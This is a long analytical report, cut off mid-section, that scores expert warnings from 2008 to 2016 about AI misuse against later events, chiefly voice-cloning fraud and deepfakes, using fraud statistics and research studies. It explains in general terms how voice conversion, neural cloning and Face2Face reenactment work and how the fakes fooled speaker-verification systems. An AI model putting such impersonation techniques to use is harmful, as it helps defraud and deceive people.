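# Early expert warnings about AI misuse, 2008–2016, scored against what happened

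## Who gave the early warnings, and what would count as one coming true?

Between about 2008 and 2016, a fairly small group of researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and computer security published warnings about how people might use AI to cause harm. They wrote about synthetic speech that passes for a human voice, software that mines personal data, computer viruses that learn, and weapons that pick their own targets. Most of these had no known real cases yet. As of December 2026, the oldest warnings are 17 years old and the most recent are ten, long enough to compare them with what people have since done.

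The people who gave the warnings wanted someone to check their predictions. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who contributed to most of the documents below, asked in *Reflections and Framing* (2014) how well AI researchers had predicted advances in their field. A committee that included him wrote in the preface to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) that it hoped the work would prove useful "for both its failures and successes" at prediction.

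### What AI could do between 2008 and 2016

The machines described in the New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), by John Markoff, did not look dangerous. The article began with a robot that could open doors and find an electrical outlet to recharge itself. It also described a program Horvitz had built to ask patients about their symptoms. When a mother reported that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen answered, "Oh no, sorry to hear that."

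Horvitz and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. In a comment that accompanied a 2012 reprint, Itamar Arel read the document as a reflection of disappointment and frustration over a breakthrough that had not come. He called deep learning a niche. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, became the leading method in the field within about four years.

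Machine perception improved first. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the 2009 discussions, Selman wrote that many AI researchers had changed their minds about the speed of progress, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". In October 2015, Thomas Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that phones understood speech and software recognised individual faces in photographs. They still described progress as slow but steady, and saw surprisingly little movement towards general intelligence.

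The 2016 AI100 report gives the fullest account of the state of AI at the end of the period. A fifth of Google's mobile searches were made by voice, and Google's self-driving cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a human champion at Go, and computers classified images better than people did on some narrowly defined tasks. Conversation was still a research problem. An amateur with a camera and ordinary software could make a relatively good film, and the panel wrote, under the heading of entertainment, that it expected the tools to get better.

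Misuse looked remote in that report because the panel believed that each application of AI needed "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". On that view, a fraudster who wanted a program for a particular fraud would have needed a research team and years of work. But as early as 2009, Horvitz and Selman had noticed that toolkits were about to bring sophisticated methods to developers well outside the research community. They listed this among several facts about the field and did not connect it with crime.

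### The Asilomar panel

The earliest of the main sources is a panel that Horvitz convened in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired with Selman. AAAI lists 25 members, counting the chairs, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden. They split into three groups. The first studied the pace of AI and popular fears of losing control of it, the second studied disruptive advances and nearer-term problems, and the third studied ethics and law.

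After several months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. (AAAI gives the date as 21–22 February and Markoff as the 25th; AAAI organised the meeting, so it is more likely to be right.) The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes between organisms. Horvitz and Selman warned against pushing the parallel far, since the biologists had faced an urgent problem during a moratorium on their own research, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". Selman later said the general feeling was that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action.

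The AAAI panel was a meeting of insiders. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from machine ethics, the small field that studies how to build moral constraints into machines, had attended. They had just published a book on that subject, so they had a stake in the point, but the membership list confirms it. The panel's members knew what AI could do in 2009 and had a fair idea of what might come next, but they had less expertise in how criminals choose their methods.

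Some panellists briefed colleagues on 15 July 2009 in a public session at IJCAI, a major international AI conference, in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announced the session. Markoff's article followed ten days later, and the chairs' interim report came out in August.

The final report seems never to have appeared, so the public has only a few paragraphs of what the panel's 25 members said about crime. Markoff expected the report before the end of 2009. In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel had not yet issued it, and the 2012 reprint repeats that sentence. AAAI still offers only the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and a pointer to the newspaper article. When the AI100 committee looked back on Asilomar in 2016, it mentioned only "a short written report".

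### Two questions in a newspaper

The two examples that people most often credit to the panel come from Markoff's newspaper article. Markoff wrote that the researchers had paid particular attention to the possibility that criminals would exploit AI systems as soon as the systems existed. He then asked what a criminal might do with synthetic speech good enough to "masquerade as a human being", and what would happen if someone used AI to mine personal information from smartphones. He didn't attribute either question to anyone by name, and no panellist answers them in the article.

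The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote in more general terms. They reported a discussion of how people, organisations and hostile governments might use AI advances "for malevolent purposes", which to their knowledge had not yet happened. They imagined malware that learns and reasons, draws on a growing number of sources of information about people, studies a person or organisation over a long time, and then does something damaging, possibly in secret. They wanted research on defences to start before there was evidence of such crimes.

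Markoff's second question has a counterpart in the chairs' report, although the report doesn't mention smartphones. His first question has none. The closest passage, on machines that simulate emotion and personality, raises psychological and ethical concerns but doesn't mention criminals. Horvitz's 2014 memo shows the same pattern. In it, he recalled that the 2009 study had warned of "criminal AI" that would infer people's location, intentions and activities from their data. He discussed speech under ethics, where he wondered whether systems that sound like people on the telephone should have to disclose that they are automated.

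Markoff probably didn't make the speech question up, since he had interviewed some of the participants and the article places the question directly after a sentence about what concerned them. But the only evidence for it is his paraphrase, and the wording is looser than later retellings suggest, because a machine could pass for a human being without passing for a particular person. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, complained that the front-page article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story".

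### The sources from 2015 and 2016

In July 2015 researchers released an open letter at that year's international AI conference, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits the idea to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. The letter, hosted on a non-profit's website as Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for such a ban, circulated the letter with 2,981 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 from other people. The letter counts as an expert warning because of the researchers who signed it, though Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking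 got most of the attention.

Dietterich and Horvitz published their article three months later in the magazine of the main computing society. It names five classes of risk: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, muddled handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. Only cyberattacks involve anyone who means harm, and even there Dietterich and Horvitz were thinking mostly of attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with the data a system learns from, rather than attacks that use AI.

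AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, grew out of the Asilomar panel. Horvitz proposed it to Stanford University in 2014 as a series of expert assessments, one about every five years for at least a century. Seventeen people, led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas, wrote the first. They were asked to describe AI's likely influence on a typical North American city by 2030, so military uses were out of scope. They covered transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poorer communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. Grosz and Stone (2018) report in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that the panel worked to a compressed schedule, drafted its sections in a single day of intensive writing, and deliberately gave little weight to views it thought too optimistic or too pessimistic. The assessment's remarks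 on misuse are scattered. The clearest is that people will be able to use AI "for harmful as well as helpful purposes", and a paragraph on politics mentions some people who were already using it for harm.

Security researchers gave a different kind of warning. They built an attack, ran it under controlled conditions and showed colleagues the result. A demonstration can settle whether a capability exists on a given date, which a panel discussion cannot. It is much weaker evidence about what criminals will do, because they may already have a cheaper method that works.

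These sources are less independent than they look. Dietterich and Horvitz both sat on the 2009 panel, as did five of the seventeen AI100 authors and four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw them. Barbara Grosz, who chaired that committee, was also on the panel and signed the weapons letter. When the same worry appears in 2009, 2014 and 2015, it often comes from the same circle of people, so a repeated warning counts once, from the date it was first published.

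### Warnings, forecasts and accidents

In this report, a warning is a published statement that harm could or will come from AI. It usually has no date or probability. A forecast has one or both, which makes it definite enough to check. Nearly every statement about misuse from 2008 to 2016 is a warning.

The difference matters because readers fill in vague words for themselves. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a workshop exercise built on an episode from 1961, when the American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to topple Fidel Castro had a "fair chance" of success. Participants asked to put a number on those words gave answers from 15% to 75%. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini similarly objects to claimed limits on AI that nobody can refute, such as "AIs can never reason". A single match, by contrast, can refute the claim that no AI system will ever beat a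 human at Go. Good forecasters are willing to commit to specific numbers, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*.

The open letter comes closest to dating its warning. Its signatories declared autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades". That could mean two years or nine, but not thirty, and it refers only to when someone could build the weapons, not to when anyone would use them. The AI100 panel dated some of its statements, for example that the typical city would rely heavily on AI for public safety by 2030, but it gave no date in its sentence about harmful purposes.

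Because the warnings did not include probabilities, we can count how many came true but cannot tell whether the people who made them were overconfident.

Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, also needs to be distinguished from accident. The first death in a partly self-driving car, in 2016, was an accident. So is Dietterich and Horvitz's example of a passenger who tells a car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour. A political operative who sends automated calls to keep people from voting, which the AI100 panel listed as an existing practice, is misusing the technology. The 2009 panel spent a good deal of time on a third possibility, an AI system that does harm unasked, which most members doubted. The distinction affects the scoring, because an accident cannot confirm a warning about criminals. It also affects the remedy,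 because engineers can fix the fault that caused an accident, while a criminal will look for a way around the fix.

### Which warnings count

A warning must meet four conditions to be scored. Its authors must have published it under their own names and have expertise in AI or computer security. It must name a concrete harm, one that a reader could recognise if it happened. It must have been published between 2008 and 2016. Finally, it must be selected without regard to what happened later.

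The weapons letter meets the expertise requirement because of the researchers who signed it, regardless of who else did. Markoff is a journalist, so his two questions count only as a report of what a named panel discussed, which is weaker evidence. A warning must also describe a concrete harm. In a comment in the 2012 reprint, Arel asks whether it would be possible to keep human-level AI from "adversarial entities" but does not say what they would do with it, so the comment is excluded. Horvitz and Selman's remark about malevolent purposes would also fail on its own, but their description of malware that studies its victims qualifies.

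The period ends in 2016 because the subject changed soon afterwards. In 2018 the University of Cambridge's *Malicious AI report* presented what the university called the first comprehensive analysis of AI misuse. Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says that the second AI100 report, from 2021, listed deepfakes among the dangers. By then people were already making deepfakes and they were in the news, so warning about them took no foresight.

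The last condition is the hardest to meet. People remember and quote the warnings that came true, while the failed ones go unread in old conference proceedings, so a collection made from memory will make the experts look more accurate than they were. Taking every concrete harm from whole documents, including the ones that now look odd, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the documents that survive tend to be by prominent people. The sample is also small, so percentages drawn from it aren't very reliable.

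### Five tests, four verdicts and two lags

Each warning that qualifies faces the same five questions.

1. Did the capability arrive? People must be able to do the thing with AI outside a laboratory. A research prototype shows only that it is feasible.

2. Is there a first case, that is, a documented real use of AI for the harm in question? Researchers' demonstrations do not count, and neither does a victim's impression that a machine must have been involved. Since early cases can go unnoticed, the true beginning may be earlier than the first case on record.

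3. Was it the kind of culprit named? If experts warn of criminals and the harm comes from a company that is acting within the law, a government that heeded the warning will have prepared for the wrong opponent.

4. What scale did the harm reach? There are three grades: isolated cases, recurrent cases, and thousands of cases a year in official or comparable counts.

5. What was the added contribution of AI, meaning how much more harm did people do than older methods would have allowed? This is usually the most difficult question, as nobody can observe the same years without AI.

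A warning is a hit if the kind of culprit it named caused the harm, the cases were at least recurrent, and AI added to the harm. It is a partial hit if a first case occurred but the culprit was different, the cases stayed isolated, or good evidence shows that AI made little difference. If no one has measured how much AI added, the verdict rests on the other four tests, with the gap noted. A warning is a miss if no case occurred by December 2026. It is too vague to score if its wording does not settle what would count as a case. One example is the AI100 panel's observation that AI "has the potential to be used for good or nefarious purposes", which is true but would be equally true of almost any tool.

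A warning without a date could still come true later, so a miss means only that it hasn't come true so far. The warning may also have prevented the harm. Horvitz and Selman wanted defences in place before the crimes began, and the signatories of the open letter wanted a ban. If either effort had fully succeeded, the result would look the same as a false alarm. Before calling a miss an error, one has to ask whether anybody acted on the warning.

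We measure two lags, one from the warning to the first case and the other from the warning to the point where cases reach thousands a year. If the first is short and the second is long, governments and companies have years to respond while the problem is visible but still small. If the two are nearly equal, governments and companies have hardly any time to respond before the problem is large.

An invented example shows how the parts of the score fit together. Suppose that in 2010 two computer scientists warned that criminals would use machine learning to forge living people's handwriting on wills. In 2015 a university group publishes a program that imitates a person's handwriting from a few pages of letters, and by 2018 anyone can download it. In 2019 a court convicts a man who used it to forge his aunt's will. After that, courts in several countries see a few dozen such cases a year. The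 capability arrived, there is a first case, the culprit is the kind named, and the scale is recurrent. The lag to the first case is nine years. The lag to thousands of cases a year has no value, because the cases never reached that number.

The remaining test is how much AI added to the harm. If the courts find about as many forged wills as they did before 2018, because people who would once have practised the signature now use the program, AI has changed the method but not the amount of harm, and the warning is a partial hit. If forged wills have doubled, and most of the new ones come from people who could never have forged anything by hand, the warning is a hit.

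Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If the program had never left the university, the warning would be a miss, even though many people in 2015 would have taken the publication as proof that the two scientists were right. If the forgers had turned out to be intelligence agencies, it would be a partial hit, no matter how many wills they forged. And if the scientists had written only that AI would undermine trust in documents, their defenders and critics could disagree about whether any forgery since 2010 counted, because the text would give them no way to decide.

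## Did criminals start using cloned voices to steal money?

Criminals have stolen money with cloned voices since January 2024 at the latest, and probably since 2019. It is much harder to say how often they do it, because the official figures depend on victims noticing or guessing that the voice on the phone was machine-generated.

### The warnings

Turton (2007) reported in the magazine PC Pro that scientists expected computers, within 10 to 15 years, to mimic human speech perfectly after hearing a single sentence. They imagined a customer who takes a call from someone he believes to be his bank manager, gives away his account details and finds his account empty. This prediction was more precise than Markoff's 2009 question about what a criminal could do with a speech system good enough to pass for a human being, because it specified a crime and a timeframe. But the article came out in September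 2007, a few months too early to count towards the score.

In September 2015 three computer scientists at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Dibya Mukhopadhyay, Maliheh Shirvanian and Nitesh Saxena, presented a working attack at a security conference in Vienna. They gave a few minutes of a victim's speech to an off-the-shelf program that makes one person's voice sound like another's. They tested the fakes on a speaker-verification system, which admits callers by comparing their voices with stored profiles. Banks were adopting such systems at the time. For most victims the system rejected no more than 10 to 20% of the fakes. In two online studies, about 100 people listened to imitations of Oprah Winfrey, Morgan Freeman and some speakers they knew only slightly, and rejected about half of them.

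Saxena said an attacker could use a cloned voice to post recordings online, leave fake messages for the victim's contacts, fabricate court evidence, or hold a phone conversation with someone who knows the victim. He expected attacks on human listeners to become more effective as the software improved, since people's hearing would stay the same.

The voice-authentication industry disputed the result for software. Opus Research, an industry analyst firm, said the failure rate was far higher than it had seen in commercial systems. It suspected that nobody had tuned the tested system properly, and pointed out that companies also check a caller's number and location. The point about tuning was reasonable in 2015, but later evidence weakened it. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) attacked three systems in commercial use, from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese messaging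 service WeChat, and could mimic 60% of speakers within a few attempts. The point about additional checks still holds. Neither objection affects the listening studies.

The third warning came from the public reaction to a November 2016 demonstration in San Diego, where Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, showed a speech editor called VoCo. The presenter turned a recording of a man saying "and I kissed my dogs and my wife" into "and I kissed Jordan three times", according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Adobe Voco ‘Photoshop-for-voice’ arouses controversy*. According to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), VoCo needed about 20 minutes of someone's speech. A user could then type anything and hear it in that voice. Adobe described VoCo as a research project.

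Eddy Borges Rey, a media theorist at the University of Stirling, said he was horrified, because lawyers and journalists rely on recordings as evidence. Another expert said the software could pose a security threat. Adobe answered that it would use watermarks, hidden signals in the audio, to show whether a recording was authentic. The Register asked whether a court would then have to disregard a genuine recording because it had no watermark. The watermarks would also have done nothing about people who used other software.

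### How a machine copies a voice

The voice assistants of the time could not easily change voices. According to Scientific American, they joined words and phrases from recordings of one speaker, so a new voice required new recordings of every word the device might need.

The Alabama group used voice conversion, in which the attacker speaks and software changes the sound of the voice. The technique was already in professional use. According to Communications of the ACM, Yamaha used it in 2014 to release a new song by Hideto Matsumoto, a dead Japanese rock star. Neupane, Saxena and colleagues made their own fakes the same way, as they describe in *The Crux of Voice (In)Security* (2019). They found recordings of a celebrity and had other people read the same sentences aloud, copying the celebrity's pace and manner. Festvox, a free academic program, compared the two versions and mapped the frequencies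 in one voice to those in the other. It could then apply that mapping to new sentences.

Festvox modelled each voice as a set of overlapping bell curves that describe the range of sounds the speaker makes. It had to learn how the sounds of one voice corresponded to those of the other from recordings of the two people. A few seconds of speech would have left out many of the sounds in the language, so the attacker needed minutes of it.

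Neural networks changed this because they could be trained on voices in general before anyone chose a victim. Wenger and colleagues tested one such system, SV2TTS, which has three parts and needs five seconds of the victim's speech. The first part, a network trained on recordings of thousands of people, reduces the clip to a list of numbers that captures how the speaker's voice differs from others. The second, also a network, uses those numbers and a written text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of the speech's energy at each frequency over time. The third part turns the chart into sound.

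The program therefore needs much less information from the victim's clip. It has already learned from recordings of strangers how English sounds and how a person gets from one vowel to the next, so the clip only has to show where the victim's voice lies among all the voices the program can produce.

Progress was less smooth than it looks from the falling numbers. In 2018 two researchers, Azeem Aqil and John Seymour, took a network trained on other speech and added Seymour's voice to the training. Tom's Guide's *Your Voice Is No Longer Your Own* describes the result as somewhat robotic but probably good enough to fool a voice login. Three years later, Wenger and colleagues tried numerous published systems, found that many copied unfamiliar speakers poorly, and ran their experiments with the two that did best. In January 2024, Schneier's *Voice Cloning with Very Short Samples* pointed readers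 to research that cloned voices in several languages from samples of one to twelve seconds.

The forecast that Turton reported was close. By 2021, a year before the forecast's deadline, free software could copy a voice from five seconds of speech, about one sentence, though the copies were far from perfect.

Cloning also became easier for people without technical skills. In an October 2016 article that the Taipei Times (2016) reprinted, Markoff described Blackshades, a program that let unskilled criminals spy on people or hold their files to ransom with a mouse click. He expected the next generation of such tools to include speech synthesis. Wenger and colleagues noted that by 2021, legitimate online businesses offered voice cloning for a fee.

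### The thefts

The case usually called the first became public in August 2019, when the Wall Street Journal reported a theft from a British energy firm that March. The firm's chief executive took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller asked for an urgent payment of €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and sent the money.

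The evidence that a machine made that voice is thin. The story came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which named neither company. No recording or forensic analysis has ever been made public, and a talented mimic could in principle have imitated the voice. Later writers have tended to leave out this doubt. Wenger and colleagues first write that the voice was "apparently" mimicked. A page later, they cite the same news report and state as fact that criminals have used neural speech synthesis in at least one highly profitable attack.

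Symantec, a security company, made a similar claim at about the same time. Infosec Institute's *Engineering voice impersonation from machine learning* reports that thieves used faked voices to steal from companies at least three times, and cites Symantec's technology chief, Hugh Thompson, as saying that one of the thefts resulted in a $10 million loss. Symantec sold protection against such attacks, and Thompson's figure is not tied to a named victim.

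The Arup case is much better documented. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a confidential transaction and suspected fraud. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, but all of them were fakes. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million. Hong Kong police announced the crime in February without naming the company. In May Arup confirmed that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images. It's unclear whether a fake voice alone would have fooled the employee, because he also saw fake faces.

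Private individuals mostly meet cloned voices, if they meet them at all, in calls from a relative in trouble. Infosec Institute tells the story of Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer whose telephone rang on his way to work. The caller sounded just like his son. According to Government Technology's *The FBI Is Now Tracking AI Scams, and the Losses Are Huge*, police and federal officials in North Texas have warned of a rise in impersonation schemes that include calls of this kind. (A cloned voice also reached voters by robocall in January 2024, but the man behind that one wanted to influence an election.)

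### What the official figures count

In April 2026 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center published its first separate count of complaints involving AI. It received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. These accounted for 2.2% of the just over one million complaints the center received that year and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. There are no comparable figures for 2024.

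The table compares the AI losses that PPC Land reports with the totals published by the center (IC3) and in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). "Business email compromise" is a fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
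| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.6% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

No row counts cloned voices separately. A criminal who uses AI to steal from a company may clone the chief executive's voice or have a chatbot write the email. Investment frauds use fake videos of celebrities, and romance frauds use chatbot-written scripts. The only published figure specific to voice cloning is for "distress scams", in which a caller imitates a family member in an emergency. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these in 2025, about 0.6% of the AI losses and 0.02% of all losses reported to the center.

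The number of people behind the $5 million is unknown, but the figures for older victims give a rough limit. People aged 60 and over, the traditional targets of the grandparent scam, filed 3,143 complaints that mentioned AI, covering every kind of fraud, with an average loss of about $112,000. If even a thousand of these had been distress scams, the $5 million would average about $5,000 each at most, so the other complaints must account for nearly all the money older people lost. The number of distress complaints could be in the hundreds or the low thousands, and the published data are not enough to determine which.

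The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, told Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) that it had 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Over a million of those reports concerned impostors, who took more than $3.5 billion. In a breakdown published in June, the FTC (2026) attributed nearly $1 billion in losses to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies, but gave no separate figure for AI.

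### How many of the voices were clones?

The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, so the $893 million total could be too low or too high. SecureWorld concludes that it is a minimum, because many victims never realise that AI was involved. But victims can also mistake a human voice on a bad line for a clone. Some may have mentioned AI because a fraudster sold them a worthless AI product, even if the fraudster didn't use AI to deceive them. SecureWorld describes the $30 million in business email losses as having a "confirmed" AI component, but the only confirmation was the victims' own statements.

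Neupane and colleagues measured, almost by chance, how often people mistake a stranger for someone they know. They played 20 volunteers clips of four speakers, including Winfrey and Freeman, and asked after each clip whether it was the original speaker. The volunteers didn't know that a computer had produced some of the voices. They accepted the real voice 82% of the time, the converted voice 58% of the time, and a different person's voice a third of the time. These listeners were calm and had just heard a minute of the real voice, which put them in a better position to judge than a grandparent who has been told there has been an accident.

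So Schildhorn's certainty that he heard his son is good evidence that the voice convinced him but poor evidence that software produced it. The same is true of most of the complaints in the FBI's count. Of the thefts described above, one rests on the word of the police and the victim, one on the word of an insurer, and at least three on the word of a security company. The others are reports from people who were deceived, and nobody has checked how many are right.

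Genuine clones may still not be rare, because they are hard to detect and some will go unnoticed. Wenger and colleagues asked 200 people to tell synthetic speech from real speech. They did no better than chance with unfamiliar voices, but were right almost 80% of the time with familiar ones. Families may do worse than that in practice, because the participants knew that some of the voices might be fake. When the researchers slipped synthetic speech into interviews with 14 people who had no reason to be suspicious, it deceived the large majority of them.

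Those results came from older tools. Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested commercial clones in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI speech only about 60% of the time. Saxena's 2015 expectation that listeners would not keep up with the software looks right.

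### Impostors managed without AI

Fraudsters were impersonating relatives, bosses and bank staff long before anyone could clone a voice, and most of them still don't need to. According to the FTC, some of the costliest impostor scams begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. The victim has never heard the bank employee's voice, so the scammer doesn't have to imitate it. Wenger and colleagues even cite a human impersonator who got past the voice check at HSBC, the kind of security system that worried Saxena.

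The trend in losses also provides little evidence that cloning has transformed fraud. Reported losses to all kinds of fraud rose by nearly 430% between 2020 and 2025, as cloning became cheap and easy. Losses to impostors, the category where a cloned voice should help most, roughly tripled, growing more slowly than fraud losses as a whole. The FTC attributes the overall rise largely to more people losing $100,000 or more, and investment scams accounted for about half of all reported losses in 2025. Cloned celebrity voices may have helped to sell some of those scams, but the figures don't measure their effect separately from the rest of the pitch.

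Still, some frauds depend on a particular voice. A finance officer may refuse a stranger but obey the chief executive. In the experiment by Neupane and colleagues, software that was already out of date raised the share of accepted fakes from 33% to 58%. If a similar difference held in real calls, cloning would nearly double the success rate of frauds that depend on recognition. That is far from certain, because criminals can also make more calls or choose victims who are easier to fool. Nobody has measured how much money cloned voices have added to the total, but the best guess for 2025 is a small fraction of it.

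### Verdicts and lags

The 2009 question counts as a hit. It names a culprit and a tool, which is enough to recognise a case, although it doesn't say what the criminal would do. Voice cloning arrived, and criminals have used it repeatedly. Even if nine in ten of the distress complaints were mistaken, the rest would still be more than isolated incidents. However, the evidence that the panel discussed the matter is a journalist's paraphrase, and nobody has measured how much AI added to this kind of fraud. The first case came just under ten years after the warning if the insurer was right about 2019. If it was wrong, the lag was at most fourteen and a half years, based on the Arup case.

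Saxena's 2015 warning that attackers would telephone people who knew the victim is a much more secure hit, because he published it under his own name and supported it with an experiment. The lag to the first case is three and a half years, or at most a little over eight if Arup is counted as the first. The lag to thousands of cases a year has not been established for either warning. The 22,364 complaints show that AI-related fraud as a whole has passed that mark, but not that voice-cloning fraud has.

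His other financial warning, that criminals would use fake voices to get through voice checks at banks, is a miss so far. The only public evidence is demonstrations by researchers and journalists, so neither lag has a value. Banks have little reason to publicise such a theft, so some may have gone unreported. Criminals may also have found that the attack gained them little. *A closer look at a Vice.com account of a synthetic spoof*, a reply by ID R&D, which sells voice verification, argues that a thief gains little from breaking into an automated telephone line and would struggle to get five minutes of good audio of the target. A few seconds of audio is now enough, but the small gain may still explain why thieves prefer to call the customer.

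The reaction to VoCo in November 2016 gets no score for theft. Borges Rey's worry about evidence was specific, but he was a media theorist, not an expert in AI or computer security, and he wasn't talking about stolen money. The objection that the software could pose a security threat is too vague to score or to measure a lag from. The Alabama study from 2015 had already given a more usable warning about voice fraud.

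## Did anyone foresee deepfakes, and who was harmed by them?

In 2016 several people foresaw that fake video would soon be convincing, and they worried about politicians, evidence and trust in what appears on screen. Deepfakes, in which machine learning makes a real person appear to do or say something they did not, reached the public at the end of 2017. Their makers put women's faces into pornography without the women's consent, and this is still the most common recorded harm. A search found no expert warnings of that use from before 2017.

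### Face2Face

Adobe's VoCo let a user generate speech in someone's voice that the person had never spoken. Eight months earlier, a German-American team had done much the same with video. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2016) presented software that copied one person's expressions onto another person in an existing video. When a volunteer opened his mouth in front of an ordinary webcam, the man in a YouTube clip opened his too. The software ran at about 28 frames a second on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card.

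The software fitted a three-dimensional model of a face to the person in the clip, using 76 numbers to describe the expression. It estimated the same 76 numbers for the volunteer, measured how far his face had moved from rest, and applied that change to the face in the clip. It then drew the altered face over the original, matching the lighting. For the inside of the mouth, it searched the clip for a frame in which the person's mouth had nearly the right shape, and warped that image to fit. This required a fairly long clip of the person talking. The software did not produce sound.

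Thies and colleagues wanted their changes to the video to be "virtually impossible to notice". In the paper, they listed teleconferencing, virtual reality and dubbing as uses, but Sophos, a security company, quoted them as saying elsewhere that the method made it "challenging to detect that the video input is spoofed". The six YouTube clips they credited all show men: Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Daniel Craig, Arnold Schwarzenegger and a singing teacher called Ken Taylor.

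The press office at FAU, lead author Justus Thies's university, asked him about misuse in an interview for *Researchers present facial manipulation software* (2016). He agreed that the risk of image manipulation was high, but said that good tools for editing photos and videos had existed for a long time. He hoped the publicity would make people more aware of the problem, and said his department was planning a doctoral project on exposing fake videos. In *Demo of Face2Face* (2016), a page for a graphics conference, the team also proposed using its own method to detect fakes. It suggested that the way a person moves between expressions is distinctive, like handwriting, so an investigator could compare a suspect video with a genuine one.

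Members of the public were more specific. Readers left 18 comments about Face2Face under *Did that really happen* (2016), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. They imagined doctored campaign advertisements, a fake released the day before an election, and evidence fabricated to jail an enemy. One saw that anyone caught on film could also claim the footage was fake. None of the comments mentioned sex. Blog readers don't count as experts here, but their comments show which dangers came to mind first.

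The technique may have led people to focus on politics. *How Do Deepfakes Do Harm?* (2019) distinguishes reenactment, which Face2Face does, from face swapping. Reenactment changes the expression of the person in a video, as a forger would need to do to fake a speech. Someone who wants to put a woman into a film she never made needs a face swap, which puts her face on the person in the original video and keeps that person's movements. But face swapping wasn't new in 2016 either. Thies and colleagues compared their results with a system for replacing faces in video that other researchers had published in 2011.

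### Warnings that came close

The AI100 panel had an obvious opportunity to raise the subject in its section on entertainment, which came out six months after Face2Face, but the section did not mention forgery. The panel expected better film-making tools, as well as automatic dubbing and translation that would adapt content cheaply for different audiences. It thought that people might spend less time with each other, and that media conglomerates might act as "Big Brothers" who control what individuals see.

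Holmes, Banks and Farid came closer to foreseeing deepfakes. In *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits* (2016), they tested whether observers could tell computer-generated faces from photographs. They were motivated by American law on child sexual abuse imagery, which depends on whether the material is photographic or computer-generated, as Holmes explained in *How Realistic is Photorealistic?* (2015). If a jury cannot tell the difference, a defendant with photographs of a real child can claim that a computer made them. This work raised the problem of computer-generated child abuse imagery years before AI could produce it, but the concern was the difficulty it created for prosecutors, and the technology was conventional computer graphics rather than machine learning.

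The best warning came in May 2017, slightly too late to be scored. Newcastle University (2017) publicised a study of pornography in virtual reality, for which researchers had collected stories about what such pornography might be like. Madeline Balaam, one of the researchers, asked whether a man who built a virtual version of his real girlfriend would do things to it that he knew she would refuse. According to VRROOM, the researchers also thought it "not unforeseeable" that people would use models of real people for revenge porn. Two and a half years later, *People are having sex with 3D avatars of their exes and celebrities* (Cole and Maiberg, 2019) described online communities that made and sold such models.

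The Newcastle researchers predicted that the victim would be a private woman and the culprit a man who knew her. They based this on a study of what people want from pornography, while most of the others who gave warnings had started from a piece of software and asked what it could do.

### One encoder and two decoders

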